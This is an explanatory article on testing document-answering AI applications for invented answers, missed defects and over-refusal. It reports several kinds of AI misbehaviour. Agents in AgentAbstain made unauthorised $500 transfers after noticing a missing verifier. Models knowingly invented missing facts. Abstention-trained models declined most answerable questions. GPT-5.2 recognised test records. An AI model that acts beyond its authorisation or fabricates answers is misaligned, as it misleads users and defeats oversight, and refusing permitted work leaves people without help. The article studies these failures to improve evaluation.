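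Most applications don't need bounding boxes, and checking the cited page is an easy first step. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong* reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%. In professional documents, a citation can also be real but irrelevant. Garre and colleagues found that models answering legal questions usually cited an existing clause, but not the one that governed the question.

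Every question in *CiteVQA* has an answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model fails to flag a problem in a document. Testers can extend the same idea to degraded items by checking the locations a response cites. A response that reports a conflict should cite both locations, and one that reports illegible text should cite where that text is. If the fact is missing, any location cited for it is wrong.

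Even a correct citation doesn't show how the model reached its answer, since the model could answer from memory and then find a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which accurately represents the cited document, from a faithful one, which reflects the process that produced the answer. To detect an unfaithful citation, the tester has to change the passage and see whether the answer changes with it.

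### Checking the judge

A person can grade 200 responses in about a day, but most teams want a judge model for larger sets. Two of the judge model's likely mistakes matter a lot in tests with degraded inputs.

A judge may accept a vague hedge as flagging a conflict. If a warranty gives the battery 12 months on one page and 24 on another, a response might read, "The battery is covered for 24 months, but please check your documents for details." A judge asked whether this response expresses appropriate caution could easily say yes, even though it doesn't tell the customer about the conflict. It is better to ask, "Does the response state that the warranty gives both 12 and 24 months?" Testers can also check whether the same hedge appears when the model is given a version of the warranty without the conflict.

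A judge may also overlook what a response leaves out, as judge models often did in experiments by Fox and colleagues and by Madiraju. The criterion should therefore name the fact that the tester removed.

Garre and colleagues' judge grades one criterion at a time and is given neither the PDF nor the reference answer, which keeps the task simple and prevents the reference answer from influencing the grade. However, the judge can't catch an invented claim that the rubric's author didn't foresee, so someone still has to read a sample of the responses that pass. Before using a rubric, Garre and colleagues also check that the reference answer passes and that a deliberately bad response fails on the criterion the item was built around. For degraded items, a vague hedge works well as the bad response.

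Next, the team needs human labels. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* gives a simple example. Two clinicians who had written a simulated patient's case reviewed a chatbot's replies about it. They recorded whether the chatbot had answered or declined, and counted declining as appropriate if the case didn't contain the information. For a document application, two people should label the responses separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the criterion needs rewriting before the team concludes that the judge is at fault.

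Judges have to be compared with people response by response. Ma and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on 200 samples and found that the average scores differed by at most 0.16 on a five-point scale, with no statistically significant difference. Similar averages don't show that the judges and experts agreed on individual responses. If people and a judge each mark 50 of 100 responses as missed flags, their rates match, but they might have only 25 marked responses in common, which is the overlap expected by chance.

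A single agreement rate can also hide the direction of the errors. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, researchers compared a model's classifications of 50 abstracts about Alzheimer's treatments with those of experts and found 82% agreement. In all nine disagreements, the model's label was "neutral" and the experts' label was "positive". Nine errors in the other direction would have given the same agreement rate but produced nine false leads.

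For a judge, the two numbers to report are the share $h$ of true missed flags that it catches and the share $f$ of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as missed flags. They also allow a correction. If the judge reports a missed-flag rate of $q$, the estimated true rate is

$$r = \frac{q - f}{h - f}.$$

Suppose a judge catches 80% of missed flags ($h$) and wrongly marks 5% of acceptable responses as missed flags ($f$). If it reports a missed-flag rate of 50% for application A, the corrected rate is 60%. The correction assumes that $h$ and $f$ are the same for every application. That assumption fails if A hedges vaguely and application B doesn't, so each application needs its own labelled sample. Each sample must also contain enough missed flags to estimate $h$ precisely. If the judge catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for $h$ runs from about 44% to 97%.

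### How many runs and how many documents?

Models can give different responses to the same input, so one run may miss a failure. If an application invents an answer to an item one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time and five runs will miss it 33% of the time. Garre and colleagues run each item five times and average the results. Reporting how many items failed at least once is also useful, because an average failure rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the items always fail or that every item sometimes does. Repeated runs can also be used to measure how stable the answers are, which Alam measured.

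More runs don't replace more documents. Five runs of 100 items give 500 responses, but they still say nothing about a 101st warranty. Questions about the same document aren't fully independent either, since one confusing layout can spoil them all. If B's 15% missed-flag rate came from 100 unrelated warranties, its 95% interval would be about 8% to 22%. Now suppose the 100 items came from 20 warranties with $m = 5$ questions each, and the correlation $\rho$ between results for the same warranty was 0.5. The variance would grow by a factor of

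$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3.$$

The 100 items would then be worth only about 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 3% to 27%.

A script can estimate the interval without a guess at the correlation. It draws 20 warranties at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate using all the items and runs that belong to each one drawn. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval clustered by source document. To compare A and B, the script should calculate both rates from the same draw and record the difference. With only 20 documents the interval is rough, but it reflects the uncertainty much better than one that treats 500 responses as independent.

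A result of zero failures needs the same care. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent items is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $r$ of roughly $3/n$, so zero failures in 100 items is compatible with a rate near 3%. The study of Alzheimer's abstracts also reports no fabricated positive findings in its 50 cases and concludes that its prompt effectively prevents them. But zero in 50 is compatible with a rate of about 6%, or more if some of the abstracts were actually positive, since the model couldn't make that error on those.

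To support a claim that the application invents answers to fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions, the developer needs 299 independent items without a failure. If the items come from only 20 warranties, and questions about the same warranty tend to pass or fail together, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% even when every item passes.

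## Do newer models and known remedies reduce unsupported answers?

Suppose a gym's application answers members' questions from its price list. A member asks what a sauna pass costs, and the application replies "£15 a month", although the list doesn't mention a sauna pass. The developer could switch to a newer or larger model, turn on the model's *reasoning* mode (in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering), or change the prompt. Any of these might reduce invented prices, but some also make the application decline questions that the list does answer, so the developer needs figures for both kinds of error.

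### What AbstentionBench found in 2025

Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025. Its 20 datasets cover five kinds of unanswerable question:

- The answer is unknown to anyone.
- The question or its context lacks a necessary detail.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.

The datasets with missing details are the closest to degraded documents. They include SQuAD 2.0, questions about research papers, and maths problems with the key facts removed.

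The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and eight are different training stages of Llama 3.1. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, counting a partial answer or a clear caveat as abstaining. The judge model agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That check used only responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it doesn't show how well the judge graded reasoning models.

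Model size made almost no difference to how often Llama 3.1 abstained on unanswerable questions. The 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 66% of them, the 70-billion model on 64% and the 405-billion model on 68%.

To measure the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. They also tested Tülu 3, a series of Llama 3.1 versions saved after each stage of training. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives average percentages before and after the relevant training.

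| Training | Abstained when it should: before | After | Correct on answerable questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66 | 46 | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B to s1.1 | 71 | 43 | 75 | 80 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last stage | 53 | 51 | 74 | 75 |
| Tülu 3 70B, last stage | 67 | 66 | 79 | 79 |

The paper's headline figure is that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. That figure averages the drops in the first two rows, which were 20 and 28 percentage points.

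The two models in each pair share an architecture and original training, but the test treated them differently. The software stopped the reasoning models after 4,000 tokens of thinking and forced a final answer. For s1.1 it also inserted the words "Final Answer:", which could discourage the model from abstaining. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating another model's worked solutions. The Tülu rows are a more direct test of training by reward, and there abstention fell by only one or two points. So the 24-point difference applies to two models and is weak evidence about reasoning training in general.

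Letting s1.1 think for longer didn't help either. As its thinking limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more questions correctly, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of maths problems and less often on another.

### Does the finding hold for newer models?

These scores come from models that developers have mostly replaced. In OpenAI's own run of AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking did somewhat better than o3, but both are reasoning models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

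In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with open models from six families, using samples from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while the non-reasoning versions were better at abstaining in four of the six families. They attribute the difference to reasoning training. But their statistical test compares the gap between the two skills, which would also widen if reasoning training improved answers and left abstention unchanged.

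The cleanest comparison is between the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, 13 of them both with and without reasoning. The application could search only wiki pages from before April 2025. Those pages contained the answers to 700 questions, while the answers to another 300 appeared only in pages written later. One of the unanswerable questions is how many armour points "copper horse armor" gives. The wiki first documented that item in July 2025.

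A model could say that it lacked the information, invent a number, or deny that the item exists. Qwen3 32B denied that the armour exists and concluded that it gives 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count only saying that the information is missing as a correct abstention, because a model with old pages can't know what somebody has added since. If an application has only last year's price list, the answer "The gym doesn't offer a sauna pass" is unsupported for the same reason.

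When the models answered from memory, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The drop was statistically significant for eight of the 13 models, and none improved significantly. In many of the cases where a model no longer abstained, it denied that the item exists, and the finding changes if such denials count as abstentions.

With retrieved passages, the effect of reasoning depended on the model. Reasoning raised correct abstention from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 83.3% to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B. Across all 13 models, correct abstention fell by about one percentage point on average. The 2025 finding therefore doesn't hold as a general rule for applications that supply documents. It may still apply to some recent models, since all five Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models in the comparison did worse with reasoning on, though some of those drops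 could be due to chance.

Thakur and colleagues also found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date, although larger models answered more accurately. With only 27 models, they could have missed a modest trend in either direction. They also tested no Claude models and only the smaller commercial models from OpenAI and Google, so their results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform.

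The differences between individual models were much larger than any trend. With retrieval and reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and Qwen3-Next 80B on 13.0%. Gemma's score may be inflated, because the same model was used to check that the test questions were unanswerable.

### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it didn't notice that anything was missing, or because it noticed and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues argued in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025) that the second happens often. They tested five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by removing a key fact. They instructed the models to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

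The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge. Others kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens, sometimes after noting that the problem lacked information.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one of these points. They also asked the models why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but the question is leading because it reveals that something is wrong.

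The internal evidence comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it works. If $x$ is the list of numbers in one layer at a given token, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}},$$

where $\theta$ is a list of weights learned from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Averaged over the tokens so far, the estimate became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most models it was right more than 80% of the time by the end.

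A simple classifier can extract this information, but the model may not use it, and some of the signal could come from odd wording left by the edits.

The remedy runs the probe at the end of each reasoning segment. When the probe's estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a warning that the question may lack information and that the model must not guess, and encourages the model to finish early. On 284 unanswerable problems, the share of correct abstentions rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. The change in accuracy on answerable problems ranged from −2.5 to +0.7 points.

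The early finish failed when Liu and colleagues used it without the warning, though a tester who counted only abstentions would have seen an improvement. Qwen3-8B's correct abstentions rose from 47.2% to 59.2%, but its invented answers also rose, from 16.6% to 30.3%, because the model was less likely to run out of tokens.

The probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a developer who rents a commercial model can't use it. Asking the model for its current answer at each pause works without the probe but still requires control over the reasoning. This method worked less well, reaching 53.1% for the weakest model.

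*AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 making unauthorised transfers of $500 in a simulation after acknowledging that the required verifier was missing. If an application can pay invoices, the tester therefore has to check its actions as well as its written output.

### Gains and losses from the main remedies

The simplest remedy is to let the model say that information is missing. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this on 18 data-analysis tasks by adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". Peng and colleagues took a similar approach with a prompt that included rules for rejecting requests. The table lists both with other remedies.

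| Remedy | Tested on | Items that call for abstention | Answerable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Insufficient data" option | Claude Opus 5.5 | Still gave the original answer: 85% before, 37% after | Never chose the option |
| Prompt with rejection rules | One RAG system from 2024 | Acceptable responses: 53% before, 84% after | Correct: 88% before and after |
| Model checks its passages and can search again | 40 configurations by Thakur and colleagues | Correct abstentions: 56% before, 46% after | Correct: 69% before and after |
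| Probe and warning | Five reasoning models by Liu and colleagues | Correct abstentions: 35% before, 73% after | Correct: 66% before, 65% after |
| Training with a reward for abstaining promptly | Four small models by Tsvilodub and colleagues | Abstentions up by 17.5 points | Correct answers down by 3 points |
| Training to abstain (Trust-Align) | Qwen2.5 3B | Correct abstentions: 36% before, 89% after | Attempted only 44% after |

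The rows use different questions and models, so they don't rank the remedies.

Giving a model **permission to abstain** is easy, and the result for Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, is encouraging. It chose the new option for 59% of the questions after the researchers withdrew the data, though it still gave the original answer for more than a third. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making needless abstention much more common. But Liu and colleagues' prompt already offered "I don't know", and the weakest model they tested used it correctly only 16.9% of the time.

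A sufficiency check, in which the model judges whether its passages are sufficient, should decide whether to answer. In the version Thakur and colleagues tested, the model could also request up to two more searches, and it correctly declined to answer significantly less often in 30 of 40 configurations. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. More searching gives the model more text that resembles an answer, although the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the check's wording. Supplying ten passages instead of five, rewriting the search query and reordering the results also made correct abstention less frequent. A team that improves its search should therefore rerun its tests on unanswerable questions.

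A separate model could instead check whether the price list answers the question, and block the response if it doesn't. Joren and colleagues' rater was right 93% of the time on difficult questions. If the separate model were that accurate on every kind of question, and 20 of the gym's next 1,000 questions had no answer in the price list, it would block about 19 of those 20, but also about 69 of the 980 that the price list does answer. Its error rate on easy questions is probably lower, and the gym can measure it on clean items.

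**Training** can produce large gains, but the loss depends on the method. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded each response with

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences of reasoning, and $k$ is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences earns 0.625. If it stops after 12, it earns about 0.92. A plain reward for correct answers and abstentions also raised abstention and cost only 2 points of accuracy, so the clearest benefit of the longer formula is shorter reasoning. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, and the gain may be smaller on real documents. The paper's abstract also gives a lower average gain, 14.7%.

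As Trust-Align became cautious, the share of answerable questions it attempted fell much further. Thakur and colleagues tested two versions of it, along with *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model of the same size trained to abstain and then explain what is missing. All three models abstained correctly more often after the training but attempted fewer answerable questions. They found that the training moved the models along the existing trade-off between the two rates without improving it.

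**Required quotations** let a program block any answer whose quotation isn't in the document. This would stop the invented £15 for a sauna pass, unless the model quoted the line "Pool pass: £15", so the program must also check that the quotation concerns the right item. A rule that accepts only quoted answers would also reject some correct ones, such as the ownership percentages in Alam's audit that a reader could calculate but not quote. A better rule accepts a calculation if the model quotes each figure it used. The tester can then count the invented answers the rule blocks and the correct ones it rejects.

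**Routing to a person** doesn't make the model better at detecting gaps, but it reduces the harm from over-refusal because somebody still answers the question. It also gives staff more work. By Thakur and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 mini would send about 38 of the gym's 1,000 questions to a person, and about 6 of the 20 unanswerable ones would still get an unsupported response. Trust-Align 3B would send about 571 and leave 2 with unsupported responses. Staff would therefore handle about 533 more questions to prevent about four more unsupported responses. If the application can act as well as answer, the software should hold the action until the person approves it, because an agent may flag a missing approval and still proceed.

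### Why one prompt can help one model and harm another

An instruction such as "decline if you are unsure" raises the amount of evidence a model needs before it answers, and that amount already varies between models. In Thakur and colleagues' test with retrieval, GPT-4.1 mini attempted 99.6% of the answerable questions and abstained on only 33.0% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions and abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable ones. The instruction could help GPT-4.1 mini a great deal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has little to gain from it and already declines about a fifth of the answerable questions.

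Turning reasoning on for Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite effect to such an instruction. Correct abstention fell to 73.7%, but the model attempted 96.0% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many real questions are unanswerable and how serious an error would be.

Models also respond differently to the same instruction. Usman's instruction not to infer sentiment stopped Phi-4 from inventing values, but four other models continued to do so.

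The right prompt depends on the application too. RefusalBench's prompt tells models to answer only from the supplied passages. In Thakur and colleagues' test, it made models decline many answerable questions. Their test allowed answers from memory, so the prompt was stricter than the task. It would suit the gym, since this year's prices can't be in any model's training data.

A developer who changes the model should therefore retest the old prompt, with and without the cautious instruction, by asking for prices that are in the list and prices that aren't. If the instruction stopped the old model from inventing a price for the sauna pass but makes the new one decline to give the listed price of a swim, the developer should remove the instruction.

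## Do constructed tests predict behaviour on real documents?

Suppose a haulage firm uses an application to answer customers' questions about delivery notes, the forms that record what a driver delivered. A tester deletes the number of pallets from 50 notes, and the application reports all 50 gaps. But the firm's real notes rarely lack the number. More often, a driver has crossed out one figure and squeezed another in beside it, or a stamp covers the last digit. The 50 passes are weak evidence of how the application would handle those notes.

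### Known answers or realistic defects

Testers know the correct answer when they plant a defect themselves. Natural defects are more realistic, and a random sample also shows how common each kind is, but someone has to decide what each one means. If one clerk reads a squeezed-in figure as 10, another reads it as 16 and a third calls it unreadable, the tester can't confidently mark any response wrong. Even annotators with a written manual sometimes disagreed about whether ConfRAG's web pages conflicted.

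A later record may show the correct figure. If the customer's warehouse counted 16 pallets, an answer of "10" was wrong. But the application had only the note, so an answer of "16" could still be unsupported. The label has to depend on what a reader can make out on the note.

Testers can compromise by collecting natural defects and planting copies of them in clean documents. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) gathered over 40,000 typing errors from Wikipedia's edit history. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) put errors from that collection into test questions and compared them with artificial noise such as random punctuation. The copied errors are realistic and the tester knows the correct answer, but errors that are rare in the source will also be rare in the test. The Wikipedia collection, for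 example, contains few misspelt names, which are probably common on delivery notes. The tester also chooses how many errors to insert, so the test doesn't show how often they occur in real documents.

### How a generator gives itself away

Defects written by one model tend to look alike. Suppose a model adds a conflicting pallet count to the end of each delivery note, always in a full sentence such as "However, the total number of pallets was 16." Drivers don't write like that. A developer who adjusts the prompt to suit these notes, or trains a model on them, may get an application that reports a conflict whenever a note contains such a sentence but still misses a crossed-out figure.

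Models can recognise tests from cues of this kind. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious formats, such as exam-style questions, drove most of these judgements. The tests covered coding, maths and safety, not defective documents. A model that can recognise a test when asked also doesn't necessarily behave differently in one.

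In the same study, a model saw a real record of an agent's work beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulation was crude and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulation was better. Document testers could similarly show a model pairs of planted and natural defects. If the model can usually tell which is planted, the defect generator has a recognisable style.

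It also helps to run the clean notes through the same generator, with an instruction to reword a line without creating a defect. The generator's style then appears in both clean and degraded notes, so it no longer reveals which notes are degraded.

### Professional documents with their own gaps

*GDP.pdf*, the benchmark of professionals' questions by Garre and colleagues, gives models the original files, such as insurance policies, property deeds and inspection reports. Some questions ask for a blacked-out figure, a value the document never reports, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Under the rubrics, a fabricated answer to such a question scores zero.

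One question concerns a medical review of the Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a group of connective-tissue disorders. It asks which types are associated with mutations in the TNXB gene and how to distinguish them. The review links the gene to one type, reports no diagnostic genetic marker for another, and gives too little evidence to distinguish the types. Models typically presented TNXB as a marker for the second type as well.

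Garre and colleagues report that most models gave fluent but fabricated answers to unsupported questions. They don't report how many of these questions there were or give a separate score for them. The best pass rate, 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, covers the whole benchmark. The files, questions and rubrics are public, so a team could score the unsupported questions separately.

*GDP.pdf* uses real documents, but its questions are not a natural sample. Garre and colleagues kept only questions that at least two leading models had failed, and rejected any that were ambiguously worded or relied on context only the contributor had. Real requests often have both faults. *GDP.pdf* therefore shows that gaps in real documents can mislead current models, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

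### Testing the whole application

Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues at the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) and EPFL, a Swiss university, tested a complete RAG system before its public release (*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, 2026). The system searches World Bank documents and uses Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative. For comparison, they ran the same questions through the same search software with GPT-5 as the model. The table gives percentages.

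| Result | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined on-topic questions that the documents don't answer (496) | 22.6 | 72.2 |
| Declined unrelated trivia questions (200) | 35.0 | 86.5 |
| Correct on questions about a single fact (189) | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| Correct on a set that includes questions combining several passages (136) | 58.5 | 85.7 |

Both systems declined fewer than 5% of the answerable questions, so over-refusal wasn't the main problem for either.

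When asked an unanswerable question about how a named livestock project in Nigeria helped farmers cope with climate change, the Apertus system described a different Nigerian project and cited a real document. On an answerable question about funding for three countries, it used real amounts from the documents but attributed Comoros's grant to Madagascar. Tests of Apertus without a document store couldn't have revealed these errors, which depend on what the search supplies and how the model uses it.

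In another case, the documents recorded a $50 million grant for a digital project in Sierra Leone, but the system replied that they contained no reference to its approval. A tester who saw only the reply might mistake it for a proper abstention. The tester needs the retrieved text to tell whether the search failed to retrieve the passage or the model failed to use it.

Dandapani and colleagues also asked GPT-5 a set of 110 questions, each based on a false version of a fact from the documents. GPT-5 corrected the false claim 18.2% of the time with the document store and 19.1% without it, so access to the documents didn't improve its correction rate. This may be partly because the search didn't always retrieve the true fact. In one case, GPT-5 replied that the retrieved material didn't mention the programme in question, which was reasonable given those passages but didn't count as a correction.

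A model's score when tested alone can also make an application built on it look worse than it is. On a standard set of harmful requests, Apertus alone complied with 31.9% and the full system with 2.2%, according to the same classifier. The 2.2% is too low, because the classifier failed on 47.5% of the system's responses. Another judge put the system's rate at 12.8%.

The documents in this audit are real, but models wrote most of the questions about them. Meeting records led to so many vague questions that Dandapani and colleagues excluded 904 of the 1,628 documents when generating the on-topic unanswerable questions, though real users can still ask vague questions about meetings. The two judge models also agreed with a person about correctness on only 54% and 59% of a 90-item sample. Both judges scored GPT-5 higher on both answerable sets, so the order of the two systems is more trustworthy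 than the exact rates.

### Reading failures and unsupported answers

Schubert and Bießmann tested 35 configurations of open models on 100 real academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme (*Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models in a High Risk Public Sector Application*, 2026). Each configuration had to list the relevant courses with their field, name, grade and credits. About 75% of the configurations had an F1 score below 0.25, and the best reached 0.509.

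*Precision* is the share of returned rows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct rows that the model returned. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, $TP$ is the number of correct rows returned, $FP$ is the number of wrong rows returned and $FN$ is the number of correct rows missed. Schubert and Bießmann counted a row as correct only if all four cells matched. The table shows how their rule would score four outputs for a transcript with six relevant courses, one of them Operating Systems with grade B. Everything else in each output is correct.

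| Output | Wrong rows | Missed rows | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the B as an 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Returns "N/A" because the B is hard to read | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Leaves out Operating Systems | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Adds a course that isn't on the transcript | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |

The scoring rule penalises an invented course the least, although it could help someone win a place they aren't qualified for. The rule also treats output in the wrong format as empty, which probably explains why two of the models scored almost zero. The low scores are good evidence that these configurations weren't ready for real transcripts, but they don't show how often a model invented something.

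Some of the failures clearly came from the extracted text. With the same transcripts, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.509 with text from MinerU, which keeps table rows together, and 0.112 with text from EasyOCR, which doesn't.

A tester can separate reading failures from unsupported answers by comparing each wrong value with the page and the extracted text. If the wrong value is in the text where the right one should be, the extraction step caused the error. If the text has the right value, the model selected or copied the wrong one. If the wrong value appears in neither the page nor the text and can't be calculated from them, the model invented it.

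### Sampling an application's own traffic

The haulage firm can find defects that occur naturally in its documents by drawing a random sample of recent requests and removing personal details. Two people then label each document without seeing the application's response. If 12 of 400 requests involve a defect that affects the answer, the estimated frequency is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. However, 12 defects are too few for a good test set.

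Reading more of the suspicious notes produces more defects for the same work. Suppose the software flags 5% of notes because of low OCR confidence or a missing page. The labellers find 80 defects in 200 flagged notes and 2 in 200 unflagged ones. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the traffic, and $d_k$ of the $n_k$ notes read from it have a defect, the estimated frequency is

$$\hat{u} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{d_k}{n_k} = 0.05 \times \frac{80}{200} + 0.95 \times \frac{2}{200} = 0.0295.$$

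The estimate is again about 3%, but the firm now has 82 natural defects. Without the weights, it would conclude that more than 20% of its notes were defective. The two defects in unflagged notes account for about a third of the estimate, so the firm should read more of those notes if the choice between two applications depends on how common defects are.

Williams and colleagues provide evidence that ordinary traffic can predict changes in a model's misbehaviour better than prompts that caused earlier failures. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. In the categories where they could compare the two methods, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary traffic predicted the direction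 correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from the earlier failures.

The replay predicted the rates themselves less accurately. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that the rates wouldn't change. It predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. Replay tests of a document application should therefore run the original files through its live parser and search. The study excluded conversations with file attachments, so its figures are no substitute for measuring missed flags in documents.

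### Turning incidents into test items

Suppose a customer complains that the application reported 10 pallets when the driver had crossed out 10 and written 16. The team should save the original file, the extracted text, the full prompt, the model version and the response, then find the stage that lost the correction. It can turn the incident into a test item as follows:

1. Replace personal details without disturbing the defect.
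2. Write down the expected response.
3. Add a clean counterpart that shows only 16, and variants with other figures and handwriting.
4. Run the item several times on the old version and record how often it fails.
5. Make the fix, then rerun the whole set.

Step 4 guards against an imaginary improvement, since an item that fails only sometimes may pass a single rerun without any fix.

Documents that made an older model fail can still be useful for testing a newer one. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), natural changes to reading passages that had caused errors in older models also lowered the scores of newer ones. Qwen2.5-7B lost 12% of its original score and Falcon-7B lost 28%.

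The team should rerun the set after any change to the model, prompt, parser or search. Each run has to start from the original files, because saved transcripts would bypass a new parser. The team should also score incident items separately from the random sample, because items chosen for a past failure can't show how often the application fails.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the tests before every prompt change, releasing the change to 5–10% of traffic, watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and reverting if results get worse. This can catch crashes but may miss an unflagged defect, because the output looks like a normal answer. If the haulage firm gets 10,000 requests a month, 10% of two days' traffic is about 67 requests. Only about two of those would involve a defect, so the firm will have to rely mainly on its test set.

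### Ranking the same systems on both kinds of defect

To establish that planted defects predict behaviour on natural ones, researchers would need to test the same systems on both and compare the rankings. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

If there are no ties, $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

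No known study has checked whether tests with constructed document defects predict behaviour on real documents, though one may exist. The closest is *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025), which ranked RAG systems on questions written by GPT-4o and on questions written by people. When the systems differed only in their search settings, the two rankings mostly agreed, with an average tau between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures that compared answers with a reference. When the systems used different models, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes close to reversed. People's questions were usually vaguer than the generated ones, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions in its own style.

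All of these questions were answerable, so the experiment doesn't cover missed flags. It also compared only four or five systems at a time, and with four, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. If the result carries over to defects, a set of planted defects would be a fair guide for choosing search settings but a poor one for choosing a model.

Another experiment shows how unstable such comparisons can be. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models questions about invented financial documents, once with only the relevant files and once with many others mixed in. The correlation between the models' scores in the easy setting and their scores on the hardest questions in the mixed setting ranged from −0.47 to +0.77, depending on the scoring rule and the items included. Sánchez draws no conclusion from this correlation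 and says the test has not yet been shown to predict results in the field. A convincing study would need many more systems and a scoring rule fixed in advance.

A comparison of how systems rank on planted and natural defects would also need a baseline, because two random halves of the same natural set won't rank systems identically. If the halves agree with a tau of 0.7, a tau of 0.65 between planted and natural defects is nearly as good as anyone could expect. If the halves agree at 0.95, 0.65 is a poor result.

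The haulage firm can run a small version of this comparison by testing two candidate applications on both its planted items and its 82 natural defects. If one application does better on the planted items but the other does clearly better on the natural defects, the firm should rely on the results from the natural defects, then look for the kinds of defect that its planted set lacks.
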